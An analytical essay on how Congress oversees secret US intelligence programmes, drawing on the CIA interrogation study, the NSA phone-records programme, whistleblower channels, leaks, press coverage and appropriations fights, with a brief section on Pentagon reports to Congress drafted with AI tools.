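Documents are a weaker guide when officials leave things out of them. One CIA prison, which the study calls COBALT, kept almost no detailed records of its interrogations in 2002. Supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing. During one waterboarding session Abu Zubaydah became "completely unresponsive", according to emails from the CIA's medical staff and lawyers, but the cables did not mention it. Random sampling of the cables could not have revealed an event they omitted. If anything, these gaps probably led the committee to understate the brutality.

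The Senate Intelligence Committee also documents how the CIA dealt with its own inspector general. The agency told the inspector general's office about the programme only after a prisoner had died, by which time it had held at least 22 people. Officers then gave the office's investigators inaccurate information, some of which appeared in its main review in May 2004. In 2005 the director, Porter Goss, asked the office not to start new reviews of the programme until it had finished those under way. In 2007 Hayden ordered a review of the office itself. The office's interview records were still valuable to the committee later, when it could not conduct its own interviews.

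The two outsiders whom the CIA asked to review the programme in 2005 were no better able to judge it. One called it a "great success", but acknowledged lacking the expertise to assess whether the techniques worked and described the review as "heavily reliant" on what the CIA's counterterrorism staff were willing to provide. The other concluded that there was no objective way to tell whether the techniques worked.

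### The replies from the CIA and the Republican minority

The CIA answered the study in June 2013, in a reply it released to a freedom of information requester (CIA, 2025). The agency accepted that it had been unprepared, had never properly analysed whether the techniques worked, and had let the contractors who designed the techniques help assess them. It also accepted that it had detained some people on a flawed reading of its powers and had not done enough to hold people accountable for poor work and management failures. But it maintained that it had corrected most of the early failures by 2003, while the committee found that management problems lasted until the programme ended.

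The CIA admitted a "limited number of misrepresentations" to Congress but denied that they were deliberate. Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014) quotes John Brennan, then the CIA's director, as saying that the record did not show that the agency had "systematically and intentionally misled" its audiences.

The CIA also rejected the finding that the programme produced no unique intelligence, but it took no position on whether the same information could have come from elsewhere, calling that unknowable. This weakens its defence, because if the answer is unknowable, the CIA had no sound basis for telling Congress and the Justice Department that the information was unavailable elsewhere.

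Senator Saxby Chambliss, the committee's senior Republican, gave the minority's response in *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). He had cast the only vote against starting the review. He argued that the programme had been effective, that most of the CIA's claims about it were accurate and that the agency had regularly informed Congress. He also objected that the review had cost more than $40 million and that the majority had changed it substantially after the committee voted to approve it.

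Chambliss's most specific challenge concerned José Padilla, an al-Qaeda recruit whom Abu Zubaydah helped to identify in April 2002. The majority counted this as a success for ordinary questioning because FBI agents obtained the information more than three months before the CIA began using its approved techniques. Chambliss replied that when Abu Zubaydah gave the information, interrogators had kept him awake for 126 of the previous 136 hours. He is right that this was not ordinary questioning, so even a check on dates depends on how the checker defines a technique. But his objection does not show that the CIA's original claim was true, because that claim required the information to be unavailable by other means.

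Chambliss also cited 766 intelligence reports that relied solely on Abu Zubaydah. That figure suggests he was a productive source, but it doesn't show how much he would have said without the techniques.

The minority's strongest complaint is that the committee's staff interviewed nobody. Feinstein says this was because the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation, so CIA employees who spoke to the committee could have increased their legal risk, and the agency would not instruct them to take part. The Republicans withdrew from the study over the same investigation. The staff used the inspector general's interviews with many of the main figures, including the former director George Tenet, but could not ask them follow-up questions.

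Staff could count prisoners and compare dates without interviews, but they needed a witness to establish whether an official who gave Congress a wrong figure knew it was wrong, so the study's evidence on that point is less complete. The emails about the tapes come close to showing an intention to keep something from Congress. The committee also found cases in which CIA officers had noticed false statements and the agency had not corrected them, which is hard to explain entirely as innocent error.

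Nobody has published another review of the files on the same scale. Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) asked readers not to treat their written dissent, *Minority Views*, as an independent report based on a separate investigation. The CIA's reviewers examined the 20 conclusions and 20 examples closely but did not attempt to check the rest. The full study remains classified, so outsiders can assess the majority's reasoning only through the summary.

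The study also came too late to influence the programme. The CIA last used the techniques in November 2007, and President Obama banned them in January 2009, before the full review began. A committee that takes almost four years to read the files can correct the record and perhaps deter a repetition, but it needs a faster way to check a programme that is still running.

### The phone-records programme

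Overseers of the National Security Agency's phone-records programme had to check statements about what the programme achieved and how its computers worked. From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears national security surveillance requests in secret, let the agency collect records of a large share of the calls made in the United States. The records included phone numbers and the times and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

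After a leak made the phone records programme public in June 2013, officials defended it by saying that surveillance had helped prevent more than fifty potential terrorist events. Their list of 54 cases also covered a separate programme that collected the content of foreigners' communications. Only twelve of the cases involved the phone records.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined those twelve using classified briefings and documents. It asked what the phone records had added to each investigation, and whether the government already had the same information or could have obtained it another way. The Board reported in January 2014 that it had found no threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect in one case in seven years,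 but he had not been planning an attack, and the FBI might well have found him anyway.

Two of the Board's five members dissented from some of its main conclusions and thought it had valued the programme too narrowly. They had a point, because the records could also quickly show that a plot abroad had no American contacts, which saves investigators time even if it prevents no attacks. But officials had publicly defended the programme by saying that it prevented attacks, and the Board was right to check that claim, as the Senate committee did with the CIA's 20 examples.

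The Justice Department had reported the error about the computers earlier, in January 2009. The court had allowed analysts to search the phone records only with numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but the agency had also been comparing each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of almost 18,000 numbers. Fewer than 2,000 of them met the court's standard, although the agency had told the court in its reports that they all did.

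Judge Reggie Walton concluded that March that the court had misunderstood the system since its first order in 2006, because the government had repeatedly described it inaccurately. The agency said it had thought the restriction covered only records already in its archive, which Walton found hard to believe. For about six months, he required the government to seek the court's approval for searches case by case.

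The agency also explained that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system. If so, the court could have questioned any official and received a sincere but wrong answer. Checking a small random sample would have worked much better. About 11 per cent of the numbers on the alert list met the standard. If a reviewer had picked three at random and asked for the evidence behind each, the chance that all three met the standard would have been about one in 800. The court could have asked for such a sample because it knew about the list from the agency's own reports.

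Sampling worked so well on paper here because the fault was common and easy to recognise. It would not have helped the court judge whether the programme was useful, which the Board could do only by reconstructing individual investigations.

### Questioning the reviewers in person

Malik and colleagues trust interviews most. Their proposal for autonomous cyber weapons would let a committee privately question the technical staff who had reviewed a weapon before the government authorised it. They argue that officials can easily fabricate a written summary, whereas a reviewer who gives false testimony has to keep it consistent through several rounds of questions. The committee could ask whether the reviewer had actually read the authorisation record, what harm to civilians they had weighed, and how senior the person who approved the review was. Malik and colleagues expect that officials would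 find it harder to sustain a lie than to admit that they had failed to notify the committee.

In a simple model of in-person questioning, each question has an independent chance q of exposing a false story, so the probability that n questions all fail to expose it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If a well-informed questioner has a 10 per cent chance with each question, twenty questions will fail to expose the story about 12 per cent of the time. If the questioner barely understands the subject and has a 1 per cent chance, they will fail about 82 per cent of the time. In-person questioning therefore depends on the expertise that committees tend to lack, though one or two good technical staff could improve the odds considerably.

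The interrogation study supports the choice of witness. In 2003 the CIA's leaders told the inspector general that they knew little or nothing about events at COBALT, and some wrongly believed that nobody used the enhanced techniques there. A committee that questioned only the director could have received the same wrong answer without anyone lying. But the study also shows a limit of the idea, because the criminal investigation kept away the witnesses who knew most. The alert list raises a different difficulty. Cross-examination is designed to catch people who are hiding something, and it may not help much when the witness is mistaken too.

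Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of their argument in classified oversight, and call it an inference from the design. They accept that questioning reviewers is a kind of police patrol, which legislators tend to neglect because it takes a lot of effort. They hope that a dated notice about a specific weapon would make the job small enough that legislators would do it. That seems plausible for a handful of notices a year, but less so if the executive sends hundreds.

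### Reports that AI helps to write

Congress demanded about 500 reports from the Defense Department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). Officials have begun to draft some of these reports with AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in 2026 that he could give a tool the relevant papers and it would draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

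Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that a short-staffed team had used the department's AI system to write a report for Congress in about a week. The team told him it was their best in five years, but a team's praise for its own report is weak evidence of accuracy. Neither man is quoted as offering evidence on whether the reports were accurate, and the department did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment.

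If every report took 200 hours, 1,400 reports would take 280,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 140 people. At five hours each, four people could do the work. Michael was talking about one kind of report, so the real saving is surely smaller, but much of this work is routine and officials have good reason to want it to take less time. Faster drafting could also mean that committees get reports on time.

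Reports may nevertheless become less useful as evidence. A long, detailed report used to imply that somebody had spent weeks on the subject. With AI, an agency can produce one without anyone examining the programme closely. Writing a report by hand also makes officials collect figures, notice when two disagree and ask somebody why. An AI tool may catch such a discrepancy or obscure it in fluent prose, and an official who spends five hours on the whole job has little time to check which it did. The department has also cut the staff of its independent weapons-testing office, so Congress has fewer other findings to compare with the reports.

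AI drafting also affects questioning, because Malik and colleagues' method needs a reviewer who knows the work, and someone who only approved an AI draft may have nothing to reveal. Congress could require each report to name the official who checked it and state which parts a person verified against the original records. It could also ask for the source papers. Michael's description implies that officials already gather these in one place before drafting starts, so sending them to the committee with the report would take little extra work.

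## Working without press, interest groups or public records

In open policy areas, outsiders give a committee free research, complaints and figures that contradict the department's, and voters notice whether their representative takes an interest. Zegart's example is James Harlan and Tom Harkin, senators from different parties and centuries who both sat on the Agriculture Committee and knew a lot about farming because they represented Iowa.

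Secrecy removes most of this help. People whose messages an agency has intercepted rarely find out, so they don't complain, and independent experts have no figures of their own to check the official ones against. Members can't build up local interest either. One congressional aide told Zegart that they can't hold "intelligence awareness fund-raisers" in their districts.

Official records eventually come out, but often too late to help anyone supervise the programme they describe. The Church committee published its findings in 1976, but its archives became eligible for release only in October 2026, and officials must first review them for secrets, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

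Zegart tried to measure the shortage of outside groups. A directory of American associations listed 25,189 interest groups in 2008, and 1,101 of them (4 per cent) dealt with foreign policy. Only seven of the hundred largest campaign contributors over the previous twenty years were foreign policy groups.

These figures are a rough guide at best, because they cover the whole of foreign policy, much of which is open to public debate. They can't show how many groups secrecy keeps out of intelligence. A directory also counts a small club the same as a large organisation with its own lawyers, and it may list a civil liberties group that sues over surveillance under domestic affairs. It would be more useful to know how many groups can examine a secret programme in enough detail to contradict the agency, but nobody seems to have counted them.

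Part of the problem is lack of interest, which declassification would not fix. In November 2007 Lee Hamilton, a former chair of the House intelligence committee, told the Senate committee that Congress was not doing its job and that the country was less safe as a result. Zegart searched four weeks of news and found no report of his testimony in any major American newspaper or broadcast. Reporters also have few hearings to attend. Zegart cites a count by Johnson showing that the intelligence committees averaged fewer than two public hearings a year between 1975 and 1990.

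Technology has given outsiders some new sources. Zegart told the political scientist Henry Farrell in 2022 that commercial satellites and social media let people without clearances follow Russian troop movements almost as they happen. Outsiders can use these sources to check what an agency tells the public about a foreign army. The sources are much less useful for checking the agency's own conduct, because satellite photographs don't show whether analysts are searching a database lawfully.

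### What the loss of outsiders does to deterrence

Suppose a committee's checks would find a particular breach of the rules with probability 0.1, and reporters, campaigners and other outsiders would find it with probability 0.4. If the two searches are independent, both miss the breach with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so at least one finds it with probability 0.46, compared with 0.1 if the committee searches alone.

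An official who weighs only expected gains and losses will break the rule if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. To deter the breach, the penalty must therefore be at least the gain divided by that chance, which is about 2.2 times the gain when outsiders help detect breaches and 10 times when they don't. Real penalties are limited, since an official can lose a career only once. If the worst realistic penalty is worth five times the gain, the official obeys the rule in a policy area open to outsiders and breaks it in a secret one, even though the committee works equally hard in both.

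The calculation assumes that outsiders are as likely to find a breach the committee misses as one it catches. The assumption makes little difference in this example.

| How the two searches overlap | Chance that somebody finds the breach | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 46% | 2.2 |
| Outsiders find everything the committee finds | 40% | 2.5 |
| The two never find the same breach | 50% | 2 |
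| No outsiders | 10% | 10 |

A more serious difficulty is that the committee's own 10 per cent may depend on outsiders. Staff learn from newspaper stories where to look, and without them the committee might find even less. But secret agencies have their own inspectors general and lawyers, who also catch some breaches. The probabilities are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

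If the same probabilities apply afresh each year, abuses last roughly two years on average before discovery with outsiders' help, and roughly ten years without it. Cointelpro, the FBI's campaign against activists, ran from 1956 to 1971.

### Press coverage and serious inquiries

Johnson, who worked for the Church committee before he became an academic, has studied what makes Congress investigate intelligence agencies. In his 2003 paper he counted four alarms since 1974 that each set off a major inquiry. *The New York Times* reported domestic spying by the CIA, which led to the Church committee. A Middle Eastern newspaper exposed the Iran-Contra affair in 1986. An intelligence failure in Somalia in 1993 and the discovery a year later that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was a Russian spy together led to a commission on the future of intelligence. The September 2001 attacks led to a joint inquiry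 by the two intelligence committees.

Johnson estimates that these inquiries took up about three years of intense investigation over 28 years. The rest of the time, oversight depended on the few members who chose to make an effort. Only two of the four alarms began with a newspaper revealing something officials were hiding. The other two were intelligence failures, so the record contains very few cases in which outsiders exposed a secret abuse and Congress then investigated it thoroughly.

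Iran-Contra shows how an outside report can reveal what a committee's own questions miss. White House staff had assured the committees' leaders in person that the rumoured operation did not exist, and the leaders believed them until the story appeared abroad. Johnson advises later overseers to put such witnesses under oath and to check the rumours even after they testify.

He later compared the amount of press coverage that ten intelligence scandals and failures since 1947 received, mainly in *The New York Times*, with how energetically officials supervised the agencies afterwards. The level of oversight often matched the level of coverage, whether light, moderate or heavy.

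The ten cases can't establish that press coverage caused the oversight. A serious scandal attracts both reporters and legislators, and an inquiry generates its own coverage. Johnson also chose the cases himself, and accepted that other scholars might choose differently. All ten had become public, so they exclude any abuses that committees investigated vigorously without the press finding out. Such inquiries would count against his theory, but outsiders can't know how many there were.

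Johnson develops the theory in his book *Spy Watching*. Slick (2018), a former CIA officer, writes in the review *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* that the book describes a cycle. A shock leads to a short, well-publicised investigation, then close monitoring, then a loss of interest until the next scandal. Sustained media attention sets off the cycle. A reviewer for the CIA's journal was less impressed, and complained that the argument was weak and that Johnson gave too few compelling reasons for his reforms.

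Some heavily covered stories led to much less oversight than the theory predicts. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Hung Out to Dry* describes the response to press reports on the CIA's secret prisons and warrantless wiretapping under President George W. Bush. Congress held a few public hearings and some closed ones, while officials resisted its requests for documents and promised to hunt down the journalists' sources. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists contrasted this with 1974, when one front-page story led to the Church committee.

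Party control is a likely reason for the difference. In 1975 the opposition controlled both chambers of Congress, whereas in 2005 the President's own party did. *Scandal Potential* (2021), a study of how allegations become media scandals, argues more generally that thin evidence can be enough for a scandal when the political and news climate is hostile, while even a well-supported allegation can fail to become one when the climate is favourable. A story may also take time to have an effect. The Senate's study of CIA interrogation grew out of a 2007 report about destroyed videotapes, two years after the prisons became news.

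### Taking a complaint to the committees

An employee who sees something wrong in a secret programme can lawfully tell the intelligence committees, but has to involve the executive first. Section 3033 of Title 50 of the US Code sets out the main route, through the inspector general of the intelligence community. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse, a breach of the law or a false statement to Congress, and a disagreement about policy does not qualify.

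The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the committees. If it does not, the employee may still approach the committees directly, but must first notify the director through the inspector general and get instructions on how to pass on the classified details safely.

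Complaints have stalled at both points where the director must act. In 2019 the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible. The acting director did not forward it within the seven days, after the Justice Department advised that the law did not require him to. Congress learned of the dispute anyway, obtained the complaint that September and later impeached the President.

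The other delay concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. In May 2025 an employee filed a complaint accusing her of withholding access to classified information for political reasons, according to an inspector general's memo reported in Newsday. Her office told the Associated Press that the inspector general's office had found the complaint not credible (*Attorney says Tulsi Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, 2026). The employee then asked to take it to the committees. The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Whistleblower Hits Her With Ultimatum Over Secret Complaint* reports that months later the complaint was still in a safe, and that the employee's lawyers wrote that they needed only the security guidance.

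On 2 February 2026 the inspector general let the Gang of Eight see the complaint. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a letter to Gabbard, dated 24 February, stating that she had still not given the employee any guidance. Gabbard had claimed that her acting general counsel never told her she needed to provide it. The Debrief reports that she learned of the duty only in October 2025, and quotes an anonymous official who said Gabbard had made every attempt to provide guidance. Her spokeswoman blamed the way the employee had filed the complaint.

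The complaint may well have been weak, but the law specifically lets employees go to the committees when an inspector general is unconvinced, so its weakness does not excuse the delay. The main defect is that the person accused also controlled the last step before Congress could hear the accusation, and even an innocent director in that position has little reason to hurry.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* says a series of front-page articles forced the release. The foundation campaigns for whistleblowers, and the timing is consistent with its account but does not prove it. If the account is right, the confidential channel worked only after the press had intervened.

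Section 306 of the Senate intelligence committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would address this defect by requiring inspectors general to give security guidance themselves, within seven days of learning that an employee intends to contact the committees. Including the 14 days for assessing credibility, a determined employee could then reach Congress in about three weeks. The committee approved the bill in May 2026 by 14 votes to 3.

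Senator Ron Wyden, who voted against the bill, welcomed section 306 but pointed out that it does not help employees who fear retaliation and do not want the director to see the details of their complaint at all. The bill also drops whistleblower protections that the committee had included in earlier years, and Wyden's amendment to restore them failed 8 to 9 on party lines. A different section would require an agency's general counsel to tell the committees whenever the agency refers a current or former employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. Members would then at least know if an agency was pursuing someone who had complained to them.

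Deadlines can't do much about an inspector general's fear of retaliation. ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), issued that April, accused Atkinson of having "aggressively advanced" a false narrative in 2019. Whatever the merits of that charge, it shows inspectors general that finding a complaint credible can bring a public attack from the director years later.

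In the earlier example, a channel that gave the committee an extra, independent 10 per cent chance of hearing about a breach would raise its total chance from 10 to 19 per cent and reduce the penalty needed from 10 times the gain to about 5.3 times. This would help, but it would fall far short of replacing the press and the public.

### Hints from members who know

A legislator can publicly object to a secret programme without identifying it. In December 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller, the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman, told the Senate that he strenuously objected to an expensive, unnamed programme that he considered wasteful and dangerous to national security. Zegart describes how newspapers then identified it as a spy satellite, and *The New York Times* reported that its cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that it could take photographs only in daylight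 and clear weather.

The hint worked because somebody else supplied the details. Otherwise the public would have known only that a senator was unhappy, which is roughly all it knows about the 2027 bill. Wyden filed two amendments to the bill's classified annex, about activities he calls "troubling" but is not allowed to describe. The chair ruled that he had missed a deadline, and the majority upheld the ruling by 9 votes to 8. Wyden says he filed five days before the meeting and can't recall the committee ever refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years there. He and Senator Martin Heinrich said they opposed the bill partly because of the activities themselves.

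Readers can't tell from this which agency is involved, or whether the activity is illegal, unwise or merely something two senators dislike. The majority can't rebut the charge in public, because its rebuttal would also be secret. Voters have to rely on the senator's reputation, and Wyden's is better than most. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the 2001 attacks. Few people outside Congress understood that he meant the bulk collection of phone records until the leak two years later.

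### The dispute over leaks

Unauthorised leaks need no official's cooperation, so they can work when the lawful routes fail, but this also makes them dangerous. Critics usually argue first that leaks harm security. After *The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping and a programme that tracked terrorist finances, a defender of both programmes, quoted by The Intercept (2014), said that such stories "will enable the terrorists to look for ways to defeat our efforts".

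A second objection would hold even if most leakers had good judgement. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret that the government ought to keep, and each has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly deciding that the public should know. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Whether the secret is kept therefore depends on the least careful person who knows it, who is unelected and whose decision no vote can reverse.

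Leaks can hurt overseers too. On 23 January 1976 the Pike committee, the House's counterpart to the Church committee, voted 9 to 4 to release its report, which would have become public as soon as the printer returned it. *The New York Times* and CBS obtained it before then. *The New York Review of Books* argued that they gained only a few days on their competitors, and that the leak "did the committee in". The House then voted to keep the report secret.

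Defenders of leaks reply that journalists also exercise judgement. The *Times* learned of the warrantless wiretapping in 2004 but held the story. Washingtonian (2012) recounts that a *Times* journalist visited the National Security Agency's headquarters in November 2004, and that the paper's publisher heard the government's objections in the Oval Office in December 2005, shortly before the paper published the story. The episode shows that editors can take official warnings seriously, but critics of leaks can also cite it, because a few unelected editors decided for about a year what voters could know.

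The phone-records disclosures of June 2013 are a good test of the lawful checks, which had already had seven years to work. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists the evidence. A court had repeatedly approved the programme, and the intelligence committees knew about it. A complaint to an inspector general would probably have failed because officials could point to the court's orders, and even a successful complaint would only have told the committees what they already knew.

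Snowden's disclosure of the programme changed the outcome. The privacy board then issued a critical report, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme. Congress ended the agency's bulk collection that June. Slick reports that Johnson considers the legislative response to Snowden modest, which is fair given how much else Snowden revealed. In 2013 Johnson said in the University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight* that it "really takes a shock" to make members concentrate on intelligence.

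The board's report also weakens the claim that exposing the phone-records programme did serious harm. If the records made as little difference to investigations as the board found, the country probably lost little when terrorists learned they were being collected. But Snowden also exposed the separate programme that collected foreigners' communications, which figured in most of the successes that officials claimed, and gave journalists many documents about spying on foreign targets. His disclosure of the phone-records programme is therefore much easier to defend than the rest.

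Even that defence relies on hindsight, because Snowden could not have known in 2013 what the board and the appeals court would conclude. The next leaker may be just as confident and wrong. But opponents of the leak need to explain how else the public would have learned of the programme, and little in the record up to 2013 suggests another way.

Johnson has proposed a more orderly way to bring in outsiders, a Citizens Intelligence Advisory Board chosen by Congress, the Supreme Court and the President. Slick doubts that it would be constitutional or add much to an oversight system he already considers the most intrusive in the world. The board might well have asked good questions about the phone records. But without the power to publish, its members would have been in the same position as Wyden, who knew about the programme and could not tell the public.

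## Making the executive respond: money, law and publication

A committee that finds something wrong in a secret programme can't order the agency to stop, but it can object and create consequences for ignoring the objection. The table lists its options roughly in order of severity.

| What the committee does | Whose agreement it needs | How the executive can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions and objects | Nobody's | Answer narrowly, or wait for members to move on |
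| Requires a report by law | Both chambers and the President | Send it late, or put little in it |
| Attaches a condition to money | Both chambers and the President | Interpret the condition narrowly |
| Refuses money | The appropriators | Ask the appropriators to pay anyway |
| Changes the law | Both chambers and the President, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto | Interpret the law generously, in secret |
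| Publishes what it knows | The committee and sometimes the whole chamber | Object on security grounds |

Objections alone may have considerable effect. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress*, a former deputy staff director of the Senate committee claims that the executive almost always drops or greatly modifies a covert action when the committees express strong reservations about it. Outsiders can't check this, and a former overseer has some reason to overestimate the committee's influence. But the claim is plausible, because a President who goes ahead despite a recorded objection will have no one to share the blame if the operation fails.

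According to the same essay, agencies benefit in return because a committee that trusts an agency can defend it with authority when the press accuses it unfairly. The committee also relies on the agency's cooperation, since the committee's small staff can't get much from officials who are determined to delay. A harsh sanction may therefore leave the committee with less of the information it needs for its next inquiry.

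Laws depend less on goodwill. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on that year's bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), describes three provisions, each more severe than the last. One required the Director of National Intelligence to report on personnel matters in a group she had set up. Another barred an intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security from spending money on certain activities. A third prohibited that office from collecting intelligence on Americans, with some exceptions.

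Senators can also refuse to confirm officials. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would give up some of this power. Senators would no longer confirm the heads of two intelligence centres, or the general counsels (chief lawyers) who serve the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence. Senator Wyden called the bill "a dramatic retreat for congressional oversight" (Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2026). His objection is strongest for the general counsels, who advise in secret on whether an activity is lawful. But confirmation does little when an administration fills a post with acting officials, as happened with the lawyer involved in the Gabbard complaint.

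### The classified annex

Each year the intelligence committees write an authorisation act. Its public text contains few figures, because the amounts for individual programmes are in a classified Schedule of Authorizations. For fiscal 2026, the public could learn that the President had requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which covers most intelligence spending outside the armed forces, but not how he proposed to divide it.

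The Act incorporates the schedule by reference, which according to the Senate Intelligence Committee gives it "the legal status of public law". An agency that exceeds a limit in the schedule breaks a law that the public can't read. The committee places the schedule in a classified annex to its report and sends the annex to the President and the appropriations committees. Any senator may read it under the committee's security rules.

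The rest of the annex contains the committee's explanations and instructions. Courts generally don't treat such report language as binding unless an act incorporates it, but an agency that ignores it must ask the same members for money the following year.

Congress's power to authorise intelligence spending is weaker in practice than it is on paper. Section 504 of the National Security Act lets agencies spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorised it. But defence appropriations acts have regularly included a clause that treats the intelligence money in them as specifically authorised until that year's intelligence authorisation act passes. The appropriators can therefore supply both the money and the permission. According to Zegart, Congress passed no intelligence authorisation act between 2004 and 2010, and the agencies kept operating.

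Even when the authorisation act passes, it may not demand much of the agencies. Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House committee, said that it had "often been a rubber stamp" for them (House Intelligence Committee, 2025). He was promoting his own bill as an improvement, but his description is consistent with the agencies' ability to operate without the act.

### The satellite that the committee could not stop

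Authorising and appropriating committees share power over money in every policy area. In policy areas that are not secret, everyone can see when an agency goes around one committee to get money from the other. A congressional aide told Zegart that if Senator John McCain, then the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, disliked something in the defence appropriations bill, he could object on the Senate floor and offer amendments.

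A member of the intelligence committee can't openly explain an objection to a secret programme, and can't realistically block the whole defence appropriations bill over one satellite. Officials know this and appeal quietly to the appropriators. Lee Hamilton said that when he chaired the House intelligence committee, agencies "frequently, continually bypassed" him. Tim Roemer, another former member, complained that officials could overturn months or years of the committee's work by persuading "two or three people on the Appropriations Committee".

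The satellite programme that Senator Rockefeller denounced in 2004 is the best-known case. The Senate intelligence committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to end it, and the appropriators overruled the committee both times. Meanwhile, the programme's reported cost almost doubled. A committee aide told Zegart in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programmes in the previous five years. Two had ended, after being funded "longer than they should have been", and the dispute over the third continued.

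The appropriators may have been right about the satellite, since the public has heard little of their side. But their ability to overrule the committee weakens all of its threats. Suppose the committee threatens to end a $1 billion programme unless the agency changes it. If appropriators carry out nine in ten such threats, refusing costs the agency $900 million on average, so it should accept any change that costs less than that. If they carry out only two in ten, the agency should refuse any change that costs more than $200 million, even though the committee has the same evidence.

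Appropriators also have little time to judge these disputes. Senator Kit Bond, then the Senate intelligence committee's vice chairman, said the appropriators' defence subcommittee usually dealt with the entire intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes". Zegart compared the fiscal 2010 workloads of the Senate's appropriations subcommittees, four of which are shown below.

| Subcommittee | Budget ($ billion) | Professional staff | Budget per senator ($ billion) | Budget per staff member ($ billion) |
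|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 636.3 | 7 | 33.5 | 90.9 |
| Labor, Health and Education | 163.1 | 2 | 11.7 | 81.6 |
| Veterans Affairs | 76.7 | 3 | 5.9 | 25.6 |
| Homeland Security | 42.9 | 3 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

The defence subcommittee handled almost three times as much money per senator as the second-ranked subcommittee, but only slightly more per staff member than Labor, Health and Education. Dollars are an imperfect measure of work, because checking a large payroll can take less effort than checking a small experimental satellite.

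The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for fiscal 2027. Much of the increase since 2010 is inflation, but the subcommittee would still need about twelve professional staff to return to the 2010 amount per staff member.

### Attempts to join the two powers

One remedy is to let the intelligence committees appropriate money as well as authorise programmes. A national security commission recommended this before the September 2001 attacks, and the 9/11 Commission repeated the recommendation afterwards. By 2011 only one such proposal had reached a vote in either chamber. The Senate rejected it by 73 to 24, and Zegart found that all but one member of its Appropriations Committee voted against it. The exception, Mike DeWine, also sat on the intelligence committee, so he would have kept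 his power over intelligence spending.

Congress tried weaker versions of the same idea:

- In 2004 the Senate voted to create an appropriations subcommittee for intelligence. The defence subcommittee, which would have lost control of the money, opposed it, and the new subcommittee never met.
- In February 2007 the Senate's intelligence and appropriations committees agreed to let their staff attend each other's intelligence hearings. Bond called the agreement weak.
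- In 2007 the House created a panel of 13 members, mostly appropriators but including three from the intelligence committee. It could only make recommendations, and the House abolished it in 2011. Instead, three appropriators could join the intelligence committee's hearings and briefings.

In the 2009–2010 Congress, Senators Russell Feingold, John McCain and Richard Burr again proposed moving the appropriations power. According to the Congressional Research Service, their resolution went to the Rules Committee but did not advance.

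Hamilton supported a merger because, in his version of the golden rule, "he who controls the gold makes the rules". Supporters add that members who already know the programmes would spend more than twenty minutes on them. Opponents reply that many intelligence systems serve the armed forces, so a separate budget would split programmes that need to work together. They also fear giving one committee too much power, and argue that overlapping committees check each other.

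The last objection would be stronger if the appropriators had time to form an independent view. When they just restore what an agency asked for, Congress gains little from a second review. But capture is a risk, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy showed, and it would be more serious in a committee that controlled both permission and money. An appropriations subcommittee devoted to intelligence seems a better compromise, because it would keep the two reviews separate and its members would have time to read the material. The Senate voted for one in 2004, so the main obstacle is the appropriators' wish to keep their jurisdiction.

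A separate intelligence appropriations bill would be another way to draw attention to the spending. The government has published the total for the National Intelligence Program since 2007, so hiding the total is no longer a reason to keep the money inside the defence bill. The amounts for individual programmes are still secret, which would make open debate on the bill difficult. The Congressional Research Service reports that some intelligence officials like the present arrangement because it has let their budget grow without much notice, which is a good argument for changing it.

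### Too many overseers, or too few?

The committees for foreign affairs, armed services, the judiciary, homeland security and appropriations share responsibility for parts of intelligence. The House intelligence committee authorises both the national and the military intelligence programmes. The Senate intelligence committee authorises only the national programme and informally advises the Armed Services Committee on the military one.

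The political scientists Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin surveyed executives across the federal government about who influenced their agencies for *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014). They found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees were involved. One possible explanation is that officials who receive conflicting demands can choose the one that suits them.

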